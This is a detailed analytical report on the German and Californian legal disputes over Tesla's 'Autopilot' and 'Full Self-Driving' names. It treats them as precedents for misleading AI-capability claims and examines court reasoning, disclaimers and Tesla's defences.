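# The Tesla “Autopilot” and “Full Self-Driving” advertising cases as precedents against AI washing

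## What Tesla sold, what it said, and what AI washing means

The Tesla advertising cases are legal disputes in Germany and California over the names that Tesla, the American electric-car maker, gave its driver-assistance software. Tesla sold a basic package called "Autopilot" and a more capable paid package called "Full Self-Driving" (FSD). Both could steer, accelerate and brake, but a human had to watch the road the whole time. In 2019 the Wettbewerbszentrale, a business-funded German association that sues over unfair competition, took Tesla to court in Munich over the names and the text around them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, later charged Tesla with misleading advertising. California's legislature also passed SB 1398, which governs how companies may name such systems.

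The disputes matter beyond cars because they are early tests of AI washing, which means overstating what an AI product can do, or how far a product or firm uses AI, to attract buyers or investors. In October 2021, an appeal court largely overturned the Munich ruling of July 2020, and the reversal became final in July 2022. The 2020 judgment is still a good record of what Tesla's website said and what both sides agreed the cars could do, and this report uses it mainly for that purpose.

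### The levels of driving automation

Engineers and regulators classify driving systems using a scale from SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers. *Der Autopilot* (Ayad and Schuster, 2020), a lawyers' commentary on the Munich ruling, sets out the scale's six levels.

| Level | SAE's name | What the human does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No driving automation | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Drives with some help, and watches the road throughout |
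| 2 | Partial driving automation | Watches the road throughout, ready to take over, while the system steers, accelerates and brakes |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | May turn to other things for a time, but must take over if the system fails |
| 4 | High driving automation | Nothing, within set limits of place, weather or time of day; the car can bring itself to a stop |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Nothing, anywhere |

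The level depends on who has to watch the road, not on how well the system drives. A system can drive a long way without help and still be Level 2. Germany's transport ministry said in October 2026 that FSD rarely needs the driver to step in on city streets (Nedelea, *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*), but it still holds the driver fully responsible.

By this test, Autopilot and FSD were Level 2 when the disputed advertisements ran. In *Irreführende Werbeaussagen über Fahrassistenzsysteme eines Pkw* (2020), Munich's regional court (LG München I) recorded as undisputed that the whole system Tesla advertised under the umbrella name "Autopilot" was Level 2. The driver had to give traffic full attention and stay ready to intervene. Ayad and Schuster would rate the system "Level 2 plus" or "Level 3 light" at most. The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV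 Suspension* (2026) classes both packages as driver assistance and adds that cars with these features could not operate as autonomous vehicles when the advertisements ran.

The terms for driving automation are inconsistent. SAE advises against using "autonomous", "self-driving" and "driverless" to classify systems, because people use these words inconsistently and misleadingly. German traffic law uses "highly automated" for Level 3, while SAE uses "high" for Level 4. SAE's name for Level 5, "full driving automation", closely resembles "Full Self-Driving", the name of a Level 2 product. Few car buyers know any of this. Ayad and Schuster suppose that an average consumer would call only Levels 4 and 5 "autonomous".

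### What Tesla told buyers

"Autopilot" came first. Tesla told LG München I that it had grouped all its assistance functions under that name since 2014.

In October 2016, Tesla began selling "Full Self-Driving" as an option and announced that every car then in production had the hardware for full self-driving, with the software to come later. The company's website carried versions of this hardware statement for years. The California DMV based its charges on website text from May 2021 onward, which used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described a system designed for short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

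In Germany, Tesla sold the package as "Volles Potenzial für autonomes Fahren" ("full potential for autonomous driving"). According to LG München I, Tesla told buyers configuring a Model 3 in 2019 that the car would drive automatically on motorways from entry to exit, including interchanges and overtaking, and would park itself. A "Summon" function would bring the car across a car park to its owner, which Tesla described as "Unglaublich, aber wahr!" ("Unbelievable, but true!"). Tesla listed two more functions under the words "By the end of the year": recognising traffic lights and stop signs, with the car stopping and setting off by itself, and driving automatically in town. Both sides later agreed that these two functions were not available at the end of 2019.

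The same page ended with a disclaimer saying that the functions then enabled needed active supervision and did not make autonomous operation possible. Autonomy would first require legal approval and proof of reliability over billions of kilometres. In court, however, Tesla also pleaded that its cars already had the equipment to drive entirely by themselves, in principle. The two statements together make it hard to tell what the package was.

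In 2024, while the Californian case was pending, Tesla changed the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The news agency dpa, in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *„Assisted Driving“* (2026), explains that Tesla plans to drop the added word once the system no longer needs a human overseer. Under that plan, "(Supervised)" describes the current product, while "Full Self-Driving" describes the car Tesla hopes to deliver.

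Since then, Tesla has used different names in different markets. By February 2026, it had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing to avoid a suspension of its dealer licence. By October 2026, its European websites had switched from "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" to "Tesla Assisted Driving". Nedelea notes that German regulators considered the FSD name misleading, while the ministry says Tesla itself offered the change. Tesla has kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States.

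### What the cars can do in late 2026

Privately owned Teslas still need a supervising driver. The newest version of the software, V15, began to reach North American cars on 21 November 2026, and about 1.7 million people worldwide pay for the system, according to 凤凰网科技's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's shareholder meeting. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, estimated that unsupervised driving would reach customers' cars "somewhere around Q2" of 2027, as quoted in Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026).

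Tesla's robotaxis, by contrast, fit the description of Level 4 when they run without a safety monitor, since nobody aboard watches the road and the service keeps to set areas. Fort Worth became the seventh city with this service in November, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). A month later, 财闻's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026) put the number at eight, all in Texas and Florida. Some of the cars are Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals.

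Tesla says its robotaxis have driven more than 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that figure includes supervised miles, and puts the total for Waymo, the American market leader, at over 200 million. Tesla's staff still move stuck Cybercabs by remote control, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

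Some Teslas now drive themselves in some places, but that does not affect whether an advertisement from 2019 or 2021 misled anyone. The impression it gave buyers should be compared with the cars Tesla was selling at the time, which were Level 2.

Later events are relevant to the old hardware statement, however, and they weaken Tesla's position. HW3 is the computer that Tesla fitted to cars from about 2019 to 2023, roughly four million of which are on the road. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, conceded in April 2026 that HW3 cannot run FSD without supervision. On 3 December, according to IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026), he added that HW3's effective memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can move data in and out of memory, is only about an eighth of its successor's, although Tesla had designed for a third. Musk blamed a component from an outside supplier and said it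 looked like a hardware defect. The outlet calculates that the effective bandwidth is about 28 gigabytes per second, compared with the 68 that Tesla published in 2019. Musk did not say when Tesla found out. Cars from 2016 to early 2019 were built with even older computers.

### AI washing as a term

The term "AI washing" is modelled on "greenwashing", which means making false or misleading claims about a company's effect on the environment. Wikipedia's article *AI washing* credits New York University's AI Now Institute with first defining the term in 2019. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive trade practices, warned companies about false or unsubstantiated AI claims. Just Food reported that in February 2024 Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, compared AI washing to greenwashing and reminded companies that securities law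 requires disclosures to be "full, fair, and truthful".

Many definitions are narrower than the one used here. TechTarget's *AI washing explained*, for example, describes a marketing tactic of exaggerating how much AI a product contains. The Tesla cases would fall outside that definition. The Munich dispute was over what Tesla's AI could do. Nobody accused the company of faking it, and Tesla's pleadings described at length the neural network that combined signals from its cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors. A definition that leaves out exaggerated ability would miss such cases, which are arguably more important for buyers, because a driver who believes that the car needs no watching is in danger even if the neural network is genuine.

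The International Trademark Association's *ai washing an emerging topic* finds no legislation specific to AI washing and no uniform legal definition of AI, but warns that AI washing may still be an unlawful business practice. A claimant therefore has to use ordinary law. The Munich judges applied ordinary law, and the phrase "AI washing" does not appear in their judgment.

### Three kinds of capability claim

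A capability claim is a product name, description or promise that indicates to buyers what a system can do. Tesla made several kinds of capability claims in its advertising, and showing that each kind is misleading requires different evidence.

**False statements of present ability** are the simplest kind, because trying the product shows that they are false. The parties in the Munich case argued partly about whether Summon worked. The Wettbewerbszentrale said that no Tesla would come to its owner at the press of a button, and Tesla answered that the function existed and worked with nobody in the car.

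**Names that suggest more than the product does** are harder to assess, because a road test shows only what the car does. Tesla's defence was that every advertised feature was present and approved. Even if that was entirely true, buyers could still have taken "Autopilot" to mean a car that needs no driver. Establishing whether they did requires evidence of what people think the word means and what else they read before they ordered.

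**Dated promises of future ability**, such as automatic driving in town "by the end of the year", are neither true nor false on the day the seller makes them. One can still ask what grounds the seller had at the time and how firm a commitment readers would take from the date. LG München I took the promise about driving in town to mean that the functions would be available by then with sufficient certainty. A missed date is a good reason to ask what grounds Tesla had, but it does not prove that the promise was misleading when Tesla made it, since honest engineers often miss deadlines.

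The hardware statement is hard to classify. It was worded as a present fact about the car's computer and sensors, but nobody could check it until software existed that drove the car unsupervised, so buyers had to take it on trust, as they would a promise. Musk's admissions about HW3 are now evidence that it was false. How harshly to judge Tesla for repeating it depends a good deal on when the company learned of the problem.

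### How misleading-advertising law works

In a misleading-advertising case, a court decides first who the audience is, then what that audience would understand from the advertisement, and then whether the product matches. In German law, as LG München I set it out, the standard is the average consumer, who is reasonably informed and sensible and gives an advertisement the attention that the situation calls for. That attention rises with the price, so a car buyer reads more carefully than someone buying shampoo. The mistaken impression must also concern something that could influence a purchase. The claimant must show a sufficient risk of deception, but need not show that any buyer was deceived. Under California's SB 1398, the test is likewise what a "reasonable person" would believe. A buyer who sues to get money back usually has to prove more, but an association or agency seeking to stop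 the advertising can generally rely on the impression alone.

Two cases and one statute apply this reasoning to the names of driver-assistance systems.

| | Who acted | Under what law | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Munich case | The Wettbewerbszentrale sued Tesla in 2019 | Section 5 of Germany's Act against Unfair Competition (UWG) | Tesla lost in July 2020; an appeal court largely reversed the ruling in October 2021; the reversal has been final since July 2022 |
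| DMV case | The California DMV charged Tesla in July 2022 (its 2026 press release dates the accusations to November 2023) | California's ban on misleading advertising by licensed car makers and dealers | The DMV found violations in December 2025; Tesla avoided suspension by changing its marketing, as the DMV confirmed in February 2026 |
| SB 1398 | California's legislature passed it in 2022 | A new section of the California Vehicle Code on naming and describing Level 2 systems | In force since January 2023 |

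## How the Munich courts judged the word “Autopilot”

On 30 July 2019 the Wettbewerbszentrale sent Tesla a formal warning, asking it to sign an undertaking to stop the advertising or pay a penalty. The association sends such warnings routinely, and sent 3,474 in 2017. Tesla refused at the end of August, and the association sued in October. On 14 July 2020 LG München I ruled for the association on every point (case number 33 O 14041/19), but fifteen months later the association lost most of what it had won.

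The dispute was over one web page, the configurator where buyers choose equipment for a Model 3 and order it. Under section 5 of the UWG, the judges had to compare what buyers would understand from the page with what the cars could do. They then considered whether Tesla's notice at the foot of the page corrected the misleading impression and whether a ban was proportionate.

### Who reads the page

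Tesla argued that its advertising addressed people interested in innovation and high-tech products, who were already well informed. The judges held that it addressed ordinary consumers who were thinking of buying a car. They saw no reason to think that only enthusiasts would visit Tesla's site, because politicians and the media were discussing the move to electric transport, the state was subsidising it, and Tesla itself claimed a leading place in the market.

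The judges did accept part of Tesla's argument. They concluded that buyers read the text in the configurator much more closely than a magazine advertisement, since the price is high and they have to decide for or against each package. This helps Tesla, because a close reader is more likely to reach the notice at the bottom.

Tesla had also commissioned a survey in which 98% of participants said that "Autopilot" did not make them think of a car that drives itself entirely. All the participants were Tesla drivers, and the judges rightly gave the survey no weight. Tesla drivers have had a briefing at handover and have seen the warnings on the car's screen, while the legal test concerns someone who has had neither. People who expected a self-driving car and decided against buying one once they learned more would also have been missing from the sample.

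The judges relied on their own understanding instead of the survey. They reasoned that, as potential buyers, they belonged to the audience and could say how it reads the words. This method is convenient and probably good enough for a simple claim about a simple product, but here it left a gap in the evidence. The judgment records no survey from the association, so the finding on what German car buyers understand by "Autopilot" rested only on the judges' own sense of the word and the documents Tesla had filed.

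### What the words suggest

The judges took "Auto" as short for "automatic" and found that, together with "Pilot", it suggests movement under computer control with no manual steering. They then turned to aircraft, where an autopilot does all the steering for certain stretches of a flight. Tesla had filed a Wikipedia article to show that the word is harmless, but the judges quoted a line from it saying that the pilot is free to concentrate on other tasks. Tesla also argued that in the car trade "Autopilot" is just a generic term for driver assistance. The judges said that they had never come across this usage in their own experience with cars, and that rivals' advertisements and the other documents Tesla had filed did not establish it.

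CleanTechnica's *German Court Overrules “Tesla Autopilot” Marketing Ban* (2022), an opinion piece defending the name, objects that pilots using an autopilot cannot go to sleep or put on a film. That is true of aircraft, but the legal question is what car buyers believe about them, and many may believe something closer to the Wikipedia line. A better objection is that the judges' own description does not support their conclusion. If an autopilot flies the plane for certain stretches, a car with an "Autopilot" should drive itself for certain stretches, which is well short of the "fully autonomous" car they said the word implies. Even this objection does not clear Tesla, because its cars needed constant watching, and a buyer who expected to stop watching for even ten minutes on the motorway would have been mistaken.

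The judges had to do more to interpret "Volles Potenzial für autonomes Fahren". Tesla said that the word "Potenzial" made it obvious that the cars could not yet drive themselves. The judges thought buyers would take the phrase to mean either that the car already had the basic equipment and could reach full autonomy with minor upgrades, or that it was ready now and lacked only regulatory approval.

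For the motorway function, the judges focused on the words "automatische Fahrt", which they thought would lead drivers to believe they could do other things during the journey. Their reasoning is weakest on Summon. They decided that it did not matter whether the function worked. Since nobody had to be in the car, they classed it as Level 5, which German traffic law did not provide for, so in their view Tesla was advertising something that drivers could not legally use. But Level 5 means driving anywhere without a human, and Summon only moves a car slowly across a car park to its owner. Tesla had also argued that the Dutch vehicle authority had approved the function for the whole EU, but the judges dismissed this in half a sentence.

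German courts normally judge an advertisement by its overall impression rather than phrase by phrase. The Munich judges made an exception because several of the phrases described separate functions, some of which buyers had to pay for separately. They found both the page as a whole and each phrase misleading. The parties largely agreed on what the cars could do. German law at the time allowed highly and fully automated driving functions but imposed duties on the person at the wheel, and it had no rules for driverless cars. The judges held that buyers would believe the cars could drive themselves and were legally allowed to, when neither was true.

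### Why the notice failed

The two sides disputed how visible the notice was. The association said that buyers had to scroll down to find it, that the print was small, and that no asterisk led to it. Tesla answered that the notice was visible without scrolling on some screens and that anyone could see there was more to read. The judges did not decide this question because they thought the notice was inadequate even for a buyer who read every word.

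They borrowed the standard from cases on eye-catching headlines, where a correction counts only if it properly informs the reader of what the seller is offering. The clarity required goes up with the price and also with the danger of a misunderstanding, and for a car both are high. The judges then found several faults in Tesla's text:

- Tesla wrote that the "currently activated functions" needed active supervision, without indicating which functions those were.
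- It went on to say that "autonomy functions" would need proof of reliability over billions of kilometres. A reader could not tell whether some of these were already switched on.
- It mentioned legal approvals without making clear which ones it already had.
- It wrote that approval could take longer "je nach Rechtsprechung", which means "depending on case law". The judges complained that this made approval look like a matter for the courts, which in Germany it is not.

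The last fault looks like a mistranslation of "depending on the jurisdiction". The error is small, but a company that relies on a disclaimer to correct its headline should probably check the disclaimer in the buyer's language.

Tesla also pointed to warnings on other pages of its site, in the manual, on the car's screen and in the briefing at handover. The judges disregarded them all, because a warning on another page counts only if an asterisk or some other clear sign leads the reader to it from the claim, and the other warnings reach buyers only after the purchase. This part of the judgment is convincing, and it answers CleanTechnica's argument that Tesla gives drivers all sorts of warnings. Those warnings may well prevent crashes, but they don't help someone who is still deciding whether to pay for the package.

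The criticism of the notice is harsher than the text deserves. The notice's first sentence said that the car needed supervision and stated plainly that autonomous operation was not possible. A buyer who reads as carefully as the judges had assumed would surely understand from this that the car could not currently drive itself. But the notice did not correct the other part of the impression, that the car had everything it needed and was only waiting for approval. Tesla even ended the notice by promising continuous updates as the car's self-driving abilities developed.

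### The order

In one paragraph on proportionality, the judges reasoned that the risk of misleading buyers was not negligible, because cars are expensive and can kill people. Tesla argued that the association had watched it use "Autopilot" for years and had waited too long. The judges rejected this because nothing showed that the association had long known of these particular statements.

The order forbade Tesla to advertise a car's features with any of six wordings:

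1. the whole block of text describing the two packages
2. "Autopilot"
3. "Volles Potenzial für autonomes Fahren"
4. the description of automatic driving on motorways from entry to exit
5. the claim that a parked car finds its owner and comes over
6. the promise of automatic driving in town by the end of the year

Each breach could lead to a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months' detention for a managing director. Tesla also had to pay €299.60 towards the cost of the warning letter.

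All six bans covered the wording as Tesla had used it on that order page. The judges did not ban the word "Autopilot" from German car advertising in general, although many readers of the news could have thought they did. Business Insider's *German court rules Tesla's Autopilot claims are misleading*, which carries a Reuters report, says the court banned "Autopilot inclusive" from Tesla's advertising materials. *Palo Alto, we have a problem*, by the law firm Spirit Legal, says Tesla may no longer use the term for its driver-assistance system.

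The association could enforce the order before it became final only if it put up €100,000 as security. Tesla appealed, and the German car-trade paper Automobilwoche reported that the company was still using the name.

### The appeal

The Higher Regional Court in Munich (OLG München) decided the appeal in October 2021, but reports appeared only in August 2022, after the case had ended. The court's reasoning is known from these press reports, not from a published judgment, and the reports all seem to go back to Teslamag, a German site about Tesla. The German technology blog Basic Thinking (2022) retold a Teslamag article. Loveday (2022), in *Tesla Reportedly Wins Autopilot & FSD Marketing Lawsuit In Germany*, relied on the American site Teslarati, which had relied on Teslamag. The trade site electrive, in *Autopilot doesn’t keep quite what it promises in Germany* (2022), also credits Teslarati.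 Loveday and electrive both wrongly call the Wettbewerbszentrale a regulatory agency, so the finer legal points in their accounts deserve some caution.

Basic Thinking and electrive agree that Tesla could go on using "Autopilot". According to Basic Thinking, the court held that the people Tesla addresses on its website understand that the cars "can neither drive autonomously nor are allowed to" in Germany. Tesla had argued the same, saying that the context on the site makes the meaning clear. electrive adds that Tesla won with a single exception, so it could also keep using "Volles Potenzial für autonomes Fahren".

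The exception was the promise about future functions, above all automatic driving in town. It had little effect on Tesla, because by the time of the reports the company had already removed the wording and was calling the function a steering assistant for cities. The scope of the exception is uncertain. Basic Thinking refers to wordings in the plural and gives driving in town as one example. Loveday reports that Tesla must now give an actual date for any function it announces, and that "by the end of the year" is too vague. This is doubtful as a statement of the law, because Section 5 forbids misleading claims but does not oblige a seller to announce dates. The problem with "by the end of the year" was that buyers would rely on it. The safer reading is that a seller who gives a time for a future function must be able to justify it.

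The OLG had not allowed a further appeal, so the association filed a complaint against that refusal with the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest civil court. The BGH rejected the complaint at the end of July 2022, and the OLG's judgment became final. The rejection means that the BGH declined to take up the case, and it gave no view on whether "Autopilot" misleads anyone. Basic Thinking therefore goes too far when it opens by saying that the BGH has decided that Tesla may advertise its Autopilot.

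### Which reading of the average consumer is stronger

| | Regional court, July 2020 | Higher regional court, October 2021 (from press reports) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audience | Average consumers interested in buying a car | The group Tesla addresses on its website |
| Basis for its view | The judges' own understanding; Tesla's survey rejected | The context on the website; no survey reported |
| "Autopilot" | Misleading | Allowed |
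| "Volles Potenzial für autonomes Fahren" | Misleading | Allowed |
| Driving in town "by the end of the year" | Misleading | Misleading |

The two courts disagreed mainly about how much a buyer knows and reads. On "Autopilot", the OLG's view seems slightly more convincing. Nobody orders a car because of one word. A buyer using the configurator also saw a list of functions and, very probably, a sentence saying that the driver must supervise them. Most Germans in 2019 presumably also knew that driverless cars were not on sale. The regional court had described the buyer as a careful reader but then treated that reader as easily confused.

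Two things count against the OLG's reasoning. First, the association needed to show only a sufficient risk of deception, so it would not be enough for Tesla that the typical visitor understood. Second, what people know about cars in general is weak evidence of what they believed about Tesla, which was marketing itself as the exception. With "Unbelievable, but true!", Tesla invited visitors to set aside what they knew about other cars. The California DMV, applying a different law to different text, found in December 2025 that "autopilot" was misleading.

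The regional court was more convincing on "Volles Potenzial für autonomes Fahren". The OLG reportedly reasoned that visitors knew the cars could not drive themselves and were not allowed to, but the phrase describes what the cars could become. A buyer who knows that the car needs a driver today can still pay thousands of euros because they believe its hardware is complete, and the notice would have strengthened that belief. Musk's later admission that the HW3 computer cannot run FSD unsupervised suggests that the belief was false for many cars. The OLG could not have known this in 2021, and it may have dealt with the point in a passage that no reporter mentioned.

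A survey could have settled much of this by showing the actual order page to prospective car buyers who had never owned a Tesla and asking them what the car would do and when. Neither side is reported to have commissioned one.

### Europe since 2022

A case before the Higher Regional Court in Bamberg shows how hard it is for a single buyer to get his money back. The buyer ordered a Model 3 online in March 2022 for €65,020, without the FSD package, and took delivery that December. In November 2023 he tried to withdraw from the contract, and later he complained of faulty wipers, a poor parking aid and sudden braking for no reason while Autopilot was on. On appeal he added that Tesla had committed fraud by selling HW3 as the basis for full autonomy when it knew that HW3 was not good enough, or did not care whether it was. Tesla replied that he had not made out a case of fraud and that the claim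 was also too late.

The judges dismissed his appeal on 22 December 2025, holding in OLG Bamberg's *Widerrufsbelehrung, Verbrauchsgüterkauf, Nacherfüllungsverlangen, Rücktritt, Mangelhaftigkeit, arglistige Täuschung, Annahmeverzug* (2025) that he had no claim on any legal ground. His right to withdraw from the online purchase had expired 14 days after delivery, and he had driven almost 74,000 kilometres by the time of the hearing. Under the more general rule in the editors' headnote, faulty digital functions, including Autopilot, do not entitle a buyer to return the whole car, and the buyer can end the contract only for the digital products. That remedy offers little to a buyer who says they bought the car for its software. The case is a poor test of the FSD promises because this buyer had never paid for FSD.

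Consumer authorities can act without a buyer or a competitor suing first. According to press reports at the time, France's consumer-protection authority, the DGCCRF, ordered Tesla's French subsidiary in June 2025 to stop deceptive commercial practices, including claims about fully autonomous driving. The authority's own text is a better source than those reports for citing the order's terms.

The biggest change in Europe came from the regulators who approve the software for road use. Dutch regulators approved FSD in April 2026, in a more restrictive version than the American one, and stated that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving". Tesla then needed approval from other countries. In September it discussed the system with Germany's transport minister, whose ministry reported on 6 October that Tesla would use a new name. Within days, Tesla's European websites used the name "Tesla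 Assisted Driving". Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops ‘Self-Driving’ Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026), a Bloomberg report, attributes the change to Tesla's wish for approval. The Munich Eye's *Tesla renames driving software in Europe amid criticism* confirms that the German site changed too. The German broadcaster ntv, in *Tesla nennt Fahrassistent nicht mehr selbstfahrend* (2026), counts this as the system's second renaming and calls the new name more honest.

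No court ordered the name change, and Tesla did not concede that the old name had misled anyone. After three years in court, the Wettbewerbszentrale won a ban on a promise that Tesla had already deleted. The regulators, however, had something that Tesla wanted, and Tesla removed the name from its German site about a month after their talks.

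## How California charged Tesla and wrote a rule on product names

The California DMV, like Europe's regulators, had leverage over Tesla, because it can suspend or revoke Tesla's licences to build and sell cars in the state if the company's advertising is misleading. The DMV opened an investigation into Tesla's advertising in May 2021, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023), and charged the company fourteen months later.

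### The charges

On 28 July 2022 the DMV filed two accusations, as California calls the formal charges in a licensing case. One concerned Tesla's licence to manufacture cars and the other its licence to deal in them. Tesla needs both because it sells its own cars. The dealer charge, California DMV's *Accusation* (2022), quotes four pieces of text that Tesla used, mainly on its website, on at least five dates between May 2021 and July 2022:

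1. the name "Autopilot"
2. the name "Full Self-Driving Capability"
3. a sentence saying that Tesla had designed the system to make both short and long trips while the person in the driver's seat did nothing
4. a description of a whole journey, in which the car works out the destination from the owner's calendar, drives there through city streets and freeways, and then finds a parking space by itself

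The DMV's later announcements list only the first three, but its lawyers still included the journey claim in the brief they filed just before the hearing, according to *Tesla Faces License Suspension in California for Allegedly Misleading Autopilot Ads* (Agraz, 2025).

The DMV argued that, by using the two names, Tesla told buyers that the car would operate as an autonomous vehicle. California law defines an autonomous vehicle as one that can drive without a human physically controlling or monitoring it, which a Level 2 car cannot do. By the end of 2023, the DMV was relying on four provisions.

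| Provision | What it forbids | First charged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civil Code § 1770(a)(5) | Deceptive claims about what goods can do | July 2022 |
| Code of Regulations, Title 13, § 260.00 | Advertising statements not based on facts | July 2022 |
| Vehicle Code § 11713(a) | Untrue or misleading advertising by car makers and dealers | July 2022 |
| Vehicle Code § 24011.5, added by SB 1398 | Names and descriptions that make a Level 2 feature seem autonomous | November 2023 |

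The late addition of § 24011.5 helps explain why sources give different dates for the charges. The DMV said in press releases that it filed its accusations in November 2023, more than a year after the date on the dealer charge. In its formal reply that December, Tesla (2023) answered a "First Amended Accusation" and referred separately to the original of July 2022. So the DMV charged Tesla in 2022 and amended the charges in November 2023, and its press office evidently used the later date. The original could not have cited § 24011.5, because the governor did not sign SB 1398 until September 2022.

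In June 2024, Juliet Cox, the administrative law judge (ALJ), refused Tesla's request to dismiss the case. She held that the accusations, if true, would support action against Tesla, according to Reuters' *Tesla must face California's false-marketing claims concerning Autopilot* (2024). She also thought it too early to end the case because the DMV had not yet had a chance to present its evidence. The hearing was scheduled for September 2024 but took place on 21–25 July 2025. The DMV planned to call two witnesses, neither of them a buyer: the officer who had investigated the advertising and a legal expert who sits on SAE's committee for automated driving.

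### How the judge read the three statements

An ALJ hears evidence much as a court does, but only proposes a decision, which the agency can adopt or change. Cox proposed hers on 20 November 2025. The public first saw it on 16 December, when the DMV adopted her findings (Mui and Nieves, 2025, *California DMV gives Tesla more time after judge calls for suspending sales*), so many reports give December as the date of her ruling. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* gives the fullest account of her reasoning, but the site is openly hostile to Tesla's marketing of FSD, so its quotations from the decision deserve more trust than its commentary.

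Cox had evidence that the Munich judges lacked. According to Electrek, she considered surveys in which people who had seen Tesla's claims said whether they thought the car could drive itself. The press accounts give no figures, so it is hard to tell how much the surveys added to her own reading of the words.

Cox thought "Autopilot" was ambiguous rather than "unambiguously false", and that Tesla was using the ambiguity on purpose so that it could mislead buyers and still deny having meant anything false. She found that a reasonable person could believe that a car on Autopilot does not need their constant, undivided attention. This is more careful than LG München I's finding that the word implies a fully autonomous car. Cox did not have to decide whether buyers expected the car to drive itself everywhere, because anyone who thinks they can stop watching the road for a while already thinks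 the car is autonomous in the Californian sense during that time.

Cox was much harsher on "Full Self-Driving Capability", calling it "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take the name to mean that the car fully drives itself. In 2024, its lawyers had also argued that "capability" referred to what the cars would be able to do after future software updates, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). These arguments conflict, because buyers can only understand the name as a promise of full self-driving if they take "full self-driving" literally. The second argument also misreads "capability", which normally means something a product can do now. A phone sold with "video capability" should record video when it is bought. The German "Potenzial", which Munich's appeal court reportedly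 allowed, points to the future far more clearly.

Tesla defended the sentence about short and long trips as a statement of what it intended to build. Cox rejected this because the sentence is in the present tense. She also noted text suggesting that only "legal reasons" were holding the cars back. A buyer who reads that the system is designed to drive alone, and that the law is the obstacle, will reasonably conclude that the engineering is finished. "Designed to" still gives Tesla's defense some support, since engineers can design a system for a purpose it does not yet achieve. The Munich regional court had found that "Volles Potenzial für autonomes Fahren" gave a similar impression. Cox's point about tense would not have applied to the journey description, which says what the car "will" do, and the reports do not mention a separate finding on it.

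### Tesla's defences

Tesla relied most heavily on its disclaimers. Its lawyers said that the statements "cannot possibly mislead any consumer acting reasonably" and that the DMV was taking words out of context (McLaughlin, 2024, *Judge Rejects Tesla’s Request to Dismiss California’s Lawsuit Claiming False Advertising*). Tesla had won most of the Munich appeal with a similar argument about context.

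In its 2022 accusation, the DMV replied that the notice on Tesla's website did not cure the violation because it contradicted the names and was therefore misleading. This goes too far, because any correction of a false impression has to contradict it. In later filings, which McLaughlin reports, the DMV made the better argument that California law forbids a seller to attract customers with misleading terms even if it tells them the truth before they buy. By then, the name has already helped bring the buyer to the order page. This rule is stricter than the one in Munich, where even the regional court accepted that a clear enough notice could have kept the headline from being misleading.

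Tesla also argued that the DMV had known about the names for years and never objected. Tesla said the DMV had investigated its advertising once in 2014 and twice in 2017 and taken no action. A regulation the DMV drafted in 2016 would have treated terms "such as 'self-driving', 'automated', 'auto-pilot'" as advertising a car as autonomous, but the DMV removed those words from the final version. Tesla said it had relied on this "implicit approval". It pleaded estoppel, which stops a party from going back on its own conduct, laches, which bars a claim brought after unreasonable delay, and the statute of limitations.

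The deleted draft is Tesla's strongest evidence, and the DMV does look slow. But the DMV didn't approve the suspect words by dropping its list of them, and the general ban on misleading advertising stayed in force throughout. The draft also shows that officials thought in 2016 that "auto-pilot" could mislead people, which any company reading it could have taken as a warning. Tesla could hardly rely on the DMV's silence once SB 1398 took effect in January 2023.

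Tesla argued that § 24011.5 is invalid on its face under the First Amendment because it restricts a substantial amount of truthful speech. It also argued that the DMV was applying all four provisions to Tesla unconstitutionally. According to Agraz, the DMV replied that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. If Cox was right about the names, that reply defeats the second argument. Against the facial challenge, the DMV said that an agency may not disregard a statute unless an appellate court has already held it unconstitutional. That is a reason for an ALJ not to decide the question, but a court still can. Tesla also objected that a hearing before an ALJ denied it a jury. The Daily Journal's *Tesla says 7th Amendment bans DMV trial over Autopilot advertising* (2025) reports that Tesla was still making this argument during the hearing.

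After the decision, Tesla complained that "not one single customer came forward to say there's a problem". As O'Kane (2025) reports in *Tesla engaged in deceptive marketing for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, judge rules*, Cox had already written that the DMV's power over vehicle advertising does not depend on proof that an advertisement deceived or harmed anyone, and that the agency may "act affirmatively to prevent deceptive advertising". German law takes the same approach. The lack of identified victims did, however, weaken the DMV's request that Tesla compensate buyers. Cox refused it because nobody had established a measurable loss and calculating one would have been impractical.

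### The penalty and how Tesla avoided it

Cox proposed suspending both licences for 30 days, which Tesla called "draconian". She answered that Tesla had given the DMV no reason to expect it to change the Autopilot name without the threat of suspension. The threat was serious. Tesla had registered more than 135,000 new cars in California in the first nine months of 2025, about 11% of its worldwide deliveries in that time, according to *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot*, a Bloomberg report carried by Transport Topics. Its plant near San Francisco can build more than 650,000 cars a year.

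The California DMV accepted Cox's findings but softened the penalty, according to its announcement, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence, so that suspension will never disrupt production. It gave Tesla 60 days to deal with its use of "Autopilot" or face a 30-day suspension of its dealer licence, which would affect sales.

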